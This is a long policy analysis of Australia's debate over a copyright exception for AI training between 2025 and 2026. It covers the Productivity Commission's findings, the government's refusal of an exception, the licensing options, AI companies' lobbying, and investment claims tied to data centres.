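APRA AMCOS also said that the Commission had interviewed only one creator group, compared with more than ten technology businesses and advocacy groups. The list of 84 people and organisations that the Commission met before August does show an imbalance, with two copyright bodies (the Copyright Agency and the Australian Copyright Council) and many more technology companies. But the inquiry also covered privacy, data sharing and financial reporting, on which technology companies had much to contribute.

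Creative bodies had some say in the inquiry. APRA AMCOS had answered the questionnaire, as had groups representing record companies, publishers, authors and production designers. The Commission cited all these responses as evidence that developers were already training on copyrighted works without consent or payment. It also cited Creative Australia, a government arts body that APRA AMCOS listed as left out. In September the Commission held a roundtable on copyright and AI, and it received hundreds of submissions on the exception before writing its final report.

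### The case for an exception

Microsoft told the Commission that Australia should have clear exceptions for analysing publicly available data, including to develop AI. The technology groups argued mainly that developers needed legal certainty before they would train in Australia. In September, BSA repeated its request for an exception.

The schools' copyright advisory group complained to the Commission that, under their statutory licence, schools already pay for online material that has "no commercial value" and whose owners never expected payment. Like CSIRO, the group wanted an exception for non-commercial use. Such an exception would help a school system build a tutoring model but would not help the companies Farquhar had in mind. Other participants pointed out that it could also be hard to enforce, because a university may sell what its researchers develop.

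The best economic evidence came from Britain, where the consultancy Europe Economics estimated that extending the country's non-commercial exception to commercial mining would raise investment in related activities by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion. The Commission thought this "very modest" for an economy of Britain's size. Australia's economy is about half as large, so scaling by size would give something like A$1 billion to A$2 billion. This is rough, because Britain already allows some mining and has a larger AI industry to build on. Farquhar's "billions" is at the optimistic end of that range, but not absurd.

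### The case against

The Australian Publishers Association told the Commission that weaker copyright would lead publishers to invest less in new local books, resulting in fewer titles and lost jobs. Record companies made a similar argument about music. APRA AMCOS cited research by the streaming service Deezer, which found that fully AI-generated tracks made up almost 30% of its daily uploads. This is good evidence that musicians face competition from AI, although it measures uploads rather than listening. It is weaker evidence against an Australian exception, because musicians will face those tracks regardless of Australian law as long as developers can train their models overseas.

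The Commission had said in August that an exception was unlikely to change which AI models Australians could use. If few developers came to Australia to train, an exception would do little harm to creators and bring the country little benefit. The clearest losers would be copyright owners who could have sold licences to Australian start-ups. The Copyright Agency was already discussing such deals, and a start-up that had promised to pay for its training data would have less reason to do so if its rivals could use the same works for free.

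Some opponents criticised the Commission's reading of foreign law. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, argued in its *NMA Productivity Commission Submission* (2025) that a broad exception would take Australia further from the United States, where courts were still deciding what developers could copy. A critique from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) said that many foreign exceptions rule out commercial use and that the Commission had played this down. But of the places the Commission surveyed, only Britain lacks any route to commercial text and data mining.

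APRA AMCOS made a stronger argument about Indigenous culture. In 2022 the Commission had recommended new laws against the unauthorised commercial use of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultural expressions, but its interim report did not consider how a mining exception would fit with them. The final report has a section on the subject. As an alternative way to attract developers, APRA AMCOS proposed tax benefits for companies that train on licensed works and disclose what they use. This would leave copyright law unchanged and share the cost among taxpayers, but it would not help developers who cannot find the copyright owners.

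### What developers can and cannot license

The Productivity Commission released its final report on 19 December 2025. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* notes that the government had already ruled out an exception on 26 October. The Commission advised against introducing one yet, but it was more sympathetic to Farquhar's diagnosis than it had been in August. It now said plainly that Australian copyright law made the country less attractive for AI training than other countries.

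The Commission based this conclusion on a distinction Farquhar had not drawn, between works that are fairly easy to license and works that are not. It thought developers could license books, music, films and journalism fairly easily, because publishers and similar companies hold the rights to many works at once and have sold licences for years, so it saw no need to change the law for these. Some large websites belong in the same group. Reddit's terms, for example, let the company license its users' posts to AI developers. X has similar rights but had not used them, while YouTube leaves the choice to each user.

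Most of the web has no such seller, and the Commission thought licensing it directly was commercially infeasible. Developers of general-purpose models rely heavily on this material. Common Crawl says its free archive of web pages supplies 70% to 90% of the training text for many language models. The Commission thought most of the archive was probably open web material, though nobody had a precise figure. Smaller models can need open web material too. Meta gave the example that an image model trained only on licensed stock photographs might recognise an elephant in a magazine but not in a child's drawing.

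The Commission accepted part of the investment claim. It concluded that developers were unlikely to train general-purpose models in Australia if they could not license the open web. This contradicts the Copyright Agency, which had said there was "no evidence" that copyright was a barrier to investment and pointed to a lack of venture capital and appetite for risk. The Commission based its view on reasoning about the cost of licences. It did not identify a company that had moved a project elsewhere because of copyright, so the agency's complaint about missing evidence is still partly valid.

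The Commission doubted that an exception for the open web alone would work, because "open web" describes only how someone publishes a work. A newspaper may print an article and also post it free online, and an exception for the online copy would undercut the licence the newspaper sells. Neither Australian nor international law has a ready definition that would separate the online copy from the printed one. The Commission also rejected an opt-out for the time being, because Europe's was not yet working well.

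Another possibility was extended collective licensing, in which one body licenses works on behalf of all owners, including those who never joined it, unless they opt out. Developers would then deal with a single organisation. But the Commission pointed out that this body might have to keep records for hundreds of millions of websites and divide the money among their owners. Developers might still prefer to train in a country where they could copy the same pages for free.

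### Three years of monitoring

The Commission recommended that the government watch developments for three years before deciding whether to hold a review. It named three things that were still unknown.

One open question was how broadly foreign copyright exceptions would apply. If American courts required licences for most training, developers would have to pay in both countries, making Australia relatively more attractive. If the courts read fair use broadly, Australia would be at a disadvantage, and the Commission thought an Australian exception might then do more to attract investment.

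The Commission also considered the effect of AI on creators' incomes. AI-generated work competes with human work, but AI can also make artists more productive, and some artists now earn licence fees. Creative industry bodies had commissioned forecasts of large losses, which the Commission considered highly uncertain. If unpaid training did cut incomes significantly, the Commission suggested looking at schemes that allow training but pay creators. If incomes kept growing and the limits on training became clear, an exception might be appropriate.

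The last question was whether a market for open web material would develop by itself. The Commission saw some signs that it might. More platforms could change their terms to allow licensing, and the internet company Cloudflare was building tools to let site owners block AI crawlers or charge them for each visit. It was unclear whether the tools would stop unauthorised copying, or whether buyers and sellers could agree on a price.

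A broad reading of fair use would make the market less likely to appear, because a developer that can copy a blog for free under American law has little reason to pay Cloudflare's price for it. Such a reading would therefore strengthen Farquhar's case on both counts. Three years may also be too short to resolve these uncertainties. The American appeal ruling against Ross came nine months into the period and left open how the law applies to chatbots.

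The Commission called waiting the "productivity maximising option". It had no modelling to support that, but it argued persuasively that a mistaken exception would be hard to undo. If parliament passed an exception and later repealed it, developers could keep using the models they had already trained, and any harm to creators might continue. Parliament could instead wait and still pass an exception in 2029 if one proved necessary. Farquhar could answer that investment is hard to reverse too, because a company that builds its training centre in Texas or Japan in 2026 will not move it to Sydney three years later. The Commission did not estimate what Australia might lose this way.

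The Commission said the government "could" set up an independent review if the issues remained unresolved when the three years ended, but the recommendation does not oblige it to act. The review might cover whether copyright still kept developers from using open web material, and whether changing the law would help. It might also cover whether copyright was still the right way to encourage people to create new works, and what could replace it if not.

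## The government's refusal and the dispute over paying creators

Three weeks after his speech, Farquhar joined ministers, unions and business groups in Parliament House for the Economic Reform Roundtable from 19 to 21 August 2025. On the last day, Sally McManus, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), announced a "breakthrough" with him on paying creators. In *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*, Shteyman quotes her as saying they had agreed to give "a real good go" to finding a model under which people "are actually paid for what they produce".

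The Tech Council's chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, described something much looser. He hoped for a "path forward" that allowed AI training in Australia with "appropriate protections for creators that make a living from their work", but said nobody had yet determined or agreed on what that would look like, according to The Guardian's *ACTU claims of agreement with tech firms over training AI dismissed* (2025). Asked on radio the next day whether technology companies would pay for training material, Kassabgi said it was too early to answer. McManus agreed that it was too early to say how payment would work.

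Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the ACTU's own statement used nearly the same words as Kassabgi's. The shared wording therefore included a promise of protections but no mention of payment. It also covered only creators who earn a living from their work, which leaves out most people who own open web material.

The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), a union for journalists and performers, welcomed the talks, but most other creative bodies dismissed them. Annabelle Herd, the head of ARIA, said technology companies should obey the existing law, and questioned how anyone could reach an agreement without copyright holders present. News Corp said the Copyright Act needed no change. The critics had good reason to be wary, because the law already required developers to get permission and a new model could easily leave copyright owners with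 less than they had.

The talks don't seem to have changed Farquhar's position much. In June 2026 he was still complaining that he would need a deal with every recording artist in the world. He objected to the number of deals, so he could consistently accept a single payment to a central body. But he had not publicly proposed one at the roundtable, and Kassabgi would not commit the Tech Council to paying. Treasury's later summary of the reform process doesn't mention the roundtable. It goes directly from the Productivity Commission's interim report to the government's decision in October.

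### Rowland rules out an exception

On 26 October 2025 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that the government would not introduce a TDM exception. The next morning, in *ABC Radio Interview*, she said that creators had a fundamental right to fair pay and fair terms, and that a clear refusal gave everyone certainty. When the presenter, Sabra Lane, asked what argument had persuaded the government, Rowland replied that it had never intended to weaken the Act. She rejected Farquhar's proposal on grounds of fairness and did not discuss the investment he had promised.

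Lane also asked twice whether authors could refuse to have their books used at all. Rowland said the Act offered "avenues", but that people disagreed about whether it was clear enough. This was a surprisingly weak answer, because a company that copies a whole novel in Australia to train a commercial model, without a licence, almost certainly infringes copyright. Some of the schemes she was sending out for consultation would remove authors' right to refuse.

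The consultation went to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum of technology companies, creative bodies, schools and academics. The Tech Council sits on its steering committee, alongside ARIA, APRA AMCOS and the Copyright Agency. The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists three priorities for the group's meeting on 28 October: licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. The department says the enforcement work deals with infringing AI outputs, so a small claims forum would help a photographer whose picture a model reproduces, but not a novelist who objects only to the training.

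### How the licences would work

A statutory licence would let an AI developer copy works ranging from a published novel to a personal blog without asking permission. The developer would pay what the Act calls equitable remuneration to a collecting society, which distributes the money. If the two sides could not agree on the amount, the Copyright Tribunal would set it. MinterEllison points out that owners cannot opt out of such a licence, so they lose control over both the use and the price.

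Under ordinary collective licensing, a society licenses its members' works, though members can withhold any they choose. A developer that finds the fee unreasonable can go to the Tribunal. The novel would be available if its owner had joined the scheme, but the engineer has probably never heard of the scheme. Extended collective licensing would also cover non-members unless they opted out, which would bring in the blog. Screenrights, which collects royalties for film and television, surveyed its members and then backed this model in its submission to the department.

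Individual deals need no change to the law. The publisher and developer negotiate, and either can walk away.

| Model | Can the novelist refuse? | Who sets the price? | Does it cover the blog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | No | The society and developers, or the Tribunal | Yes |
| Collective licence | Yes | The society, subject to the Tribunal | Only if the engineer joins |
| Extended collective licence | Yes, by opting out | Usually the society and developers | Yes, unless the engineer opts out |
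| Individual deal | Yes | The owner and developer | Only if the developer finds the engineer and they agree |

The statutory licence best addresses Farquhar's complaint about having to make too many deals, and it still pays creators. But developers could avoid the fee by training in Texas, so if the Tribunal set a price that creators thought fair, perhaps no developer would pay it.

### Lobbying and the proposed creators' fund

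The lobbying continued after the refusal. In February 2026 officials prepared a minister's brief for a meeting with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The Department of Industry's *Bilateral* (2026) says the government wanted "major investments" from Anthropic and wanted to know what alternatives outside the Copyright Act the company had explored. In March Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, said publicly that Australia's copyright laws were "not working" in the AI age.

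Amodei also asked to meet Treasurer Jim Chalmers about barriers to training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to AFP's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). Treasury (2026) advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders. It also disputed Anthropic's claim that American law was settled, pointing to 81 AI copyright lawsuits under way there in February. The Attorney-General's Department had by then received 57 submissions on whether to keep voluntary licensing or create one of two collective schemes. Anthropic was not a member of the reference group and had not made a submission.

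In late June, independent senator David Pocock said a whistleblower had told him of a plan to trade a copyright exemption for at least $50 billion of data centres and a fund for creators worth about $350 million a year. He called it the "ultimate dirty deal", and the government called his account inaccurate. Reports differ on whose plan it was. The Next Web's *Australia’s AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag* (2026) describes a push by industry, while Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) refers to a cabinet-level proposal.

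The idea of a fund has some support beyond Pocock's informant. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reports that Anthropic was reportedly offering a pool of money for content if there was a simple way to make overall deals with owners. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) adds that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before listing on the stock exchange.

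APRA AMCOS puts the size of Australia's creative industries at $67 billion, so a fund of $350 million a year would equal about 0.5 per cent of that. The fund's managers would decide what to pay a songwriter, whereas under a licence she could ask for more money or refuse. A fund could still suit small creators, since nobody would have to trace which blog or song a model had used.

The Next Web reported that ministers were divided, with Charlton and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, the keenest on AI investment, while Rowland and the arts minister, Tony Burke, wanted to protect creators. In May, eighteen media and creative organisations, including News Corp and Nine Entertainment, had already issued a joint statement against reopening the question.

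### Albanese's promise of control

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tried to satisfy both groups in a speech on 15 July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control of "the price and value of their work". He said, "Anything less, is theft." He also said he was serious about attracting frontier AI investment and wanted global firms to develop AI in Australia. He announced mandatory national standards for AI, with legislation planned for early 2027.

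Taken literally, the promise rules out a statutory licence, because a tribunal could set the price and the artist could not refuse. Extended collective licensing would fit the promise only if the right to opt out counts as control. Individual deals and ordinary collective licensing fit more easily, and both are available under existing law. ARIA drew that conclusion, with Herd saying it was time for AI companies "to get on with licensing" (Jenke, 2026, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*).

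The next morning, in *Radio interview*, an interviewer asked Rowland whether she was open to a flat fee or minimum payment for data mining. She answered that the government was not revisiting its decision on an exception and would not trade away owners' "control and payment". She did not say whether a flat fee would trade those away.

### The options leaked in September

On 15 September Pocock tabled slides from a government consultation called "AI on Australian Terms". Under both options in the slides, creators who did not want AI companies to train on their work would have to protect it digitally. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) quotes "control" and "compensation" among the document's principles, along with certainty for AI companies.

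One option resembles extended collective licensing. AI companies would make deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which would also license the work of non-members in the same industry. A central administrator or the licensing bodies would distribute the payments.

The other option would set a quota of licensing deals. Once an AI company met the quota, it could train on any other unprotected work without paying more. The slides didn't specify how large the quota would be, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026).

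Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called the proposals "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That is unfair to the first option, under which owners would be paid whether or not they belong to a collecting society. It does describe the second option for owners outside the quota deals, because their work would be free to copy unless they had locked it.

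The quota follows the Productivity Commission's distinction between works that are fairly easy to license and the open web. Large publishers and record companies would probably get deals, and developers could use millions of blogs without tracing their owners. But the quota could weaken publishers that the developer could easily have paid. Suppose it required deals with five book publishers. The developer could buy from the five that charged the least, and a sixth would have little to sell except access to files it had locked. Publishers that foresaw this would compete to be among the five, which would push down the price for all of them.

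Printed books are another problem because they cannot carry a digital lock. Anthropic has bought and scanned millions of them in the United States. Without a separate legal rule for print, a novelist outside the quota might have no practical way to refuse AI training on their work.

The government could argue that an artist who is able to opt out has the control Albanese promised. Kate Gilchrist, a legal and content executive at the ABC, the national broadcaster, told parliament that this would not work for the ABC because it "cannot scour the internet" to opt out on every site that carries its material (Kaye, *Anthropic tells Australia it’s open to laws requiring reporting*, 2026). In October, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) compared the leaked plan with the one that British ministers had abandoned. All 23 members of a British creators'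 group wrote to the Australian government opposing the plan (Creators' Rights Alliance, *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). The MEAA, which had welcomed the roundtable talks a year earlier, criticised the government for meeting OpenAI and Anthropic executives days after the leak (VicNews, *Opt in to opt out?*, 2026).

Neither option is government policy. According to EconoTimes' paraphrase, Rowland said on 29 September that she favoured voluntary licensing, was considering a wide range of approaches, and was not pursuing a "broad" exception. If she did use the word "broad", she left more room for an exception than in 2025, when she ruled one out without qualification. Public submissions closed on 9 October. The copyright changes that parliament passed on 31 March 2026 concern online learning and orphan works, whose owners cannot be found, according to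 IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*. Developers therefore still need permission to train AI on copyrighted works in Australia, and the government has not decided whether to replace that rule, or with what.

### Is licensing everything impossible?

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI held its first hearing on 6 October. Anthropic told the inquiry that copyright law was preventing it from training its models in Australia and asked for targeted exemptions similar to the opt-out model, according to AAP's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Its representative Jeffrey Bleich called licensing every piece of training content "technically impossible". Neely, a business adviser, replied in the short commentary *Technically impossible* (2026) that "impossible" usually means "expensive for us".

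Neely is right that the obstacle is cost. Bleich's claim is nearly true for the open web, where finding a work's owner usually costs more than a licence is worth, but not for recorded music or much of publishing.

The ABC told the committee that the argument was a fallacy, because the broadcaster managed large numbers of copyright contracts on a much smaller budget. Its experience shows a developer could license plenty of professional work. It is less relevant to blogs and forums, whose owners are harder to find than the writers and producers a broadcaster deals with.

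A developer could also train on less material. According to Neely's account of a Capital Brief report, the Australian start-up Trellis Data argues that Australia can build competitive models without weakening copyright, and cites its own profitable models as proof. Neely notes that this does not necessarily contradict Bleich, since a narrow commercial model may need far less material than a general chatbot.

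AI developers and copyright owners sometimes disagree about whether they are negotiating, even when the owner is large. The ABC's managing director, Hugh Marks, said Anthropic was in commercial talks about using the broadcaster's content for training. Capital Brief's *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content* (2026) reported that the company denied this. The Copyright Agency did reach a deal with Commonwealth Bank, which agreed to pay for its workplace AI tools to use news articles, research papers and book extracts. That deal covers material the bank's tools can read, so it is weak evidence that developers will pay to train on copyrighted works.

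### Data centres built, training withheld

In 2025, Farquhar had no named company to support his claim about investment, but two have since supported it. Anthropic proposed to invest US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) in Australia. Treasury said in a briefing that Anthropic's spending on model development and related infrastructure was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", Australasian Lawyer reported. OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said in September 2026 that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until it could get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers".

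Both companies were negotiating over the law, so they had a reason to exaggerate its importance. Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, went too far when he said that investment conditional on rewriting a country's intellectual property law "is not investment". Companies often make investments depend on tax or planning rules. He made a better point when he asked the companies to say what they needed and negotiate a price. If they refused a reasonable price, they would be objecting to paying, not to the difficulty of finding copyright owners.

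In March 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that delays in copyright reform were a hurdle to Anthropic both training and running its models in Australia. The law had not changed by September, but Anthropic had by then signed a lease for part of a proposed $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland. Information Age reported that the company was expected to run Claude there, and to train models only if the law changed, so copyright evidently had not stopped it from planning to host its models.

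Treasury also listed slow planning approvals as a barrier, and the local council had not yet approved the Queensland hub. But planning delays would affect the hub whether it trained models or ran them, so they do not explain why Anthropic would run models there and train them elsewhere.

Copyright or the location of customers could explain it. Anthropic said Australian businesses and government agencies often asked it for local computing capacity, particularly when they had rules about where their data must stay. Those customers need the model to run in Australia but have little reason to care where Anthropic trained it. A company might therefore train in the United States, where it already has engineers and equipment, even if Australian law allowed the copying.

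If copyright reform brought in even a tenth of Anthropic's US$15 billion, Farquhar's "billions of dollars" would be right. But the published figure does not separate training from other computing, and some of that spending might come without reform. Much of the cost of an AI data centre is also for chips, which Australia would have to import. Ed Husic, a former industry minister, said Australia had "negotiating leverage" and warned against an impulse buy. Australia could use that leverage by asking for a binding commitment to a stated amount of training before parliament changed the law.
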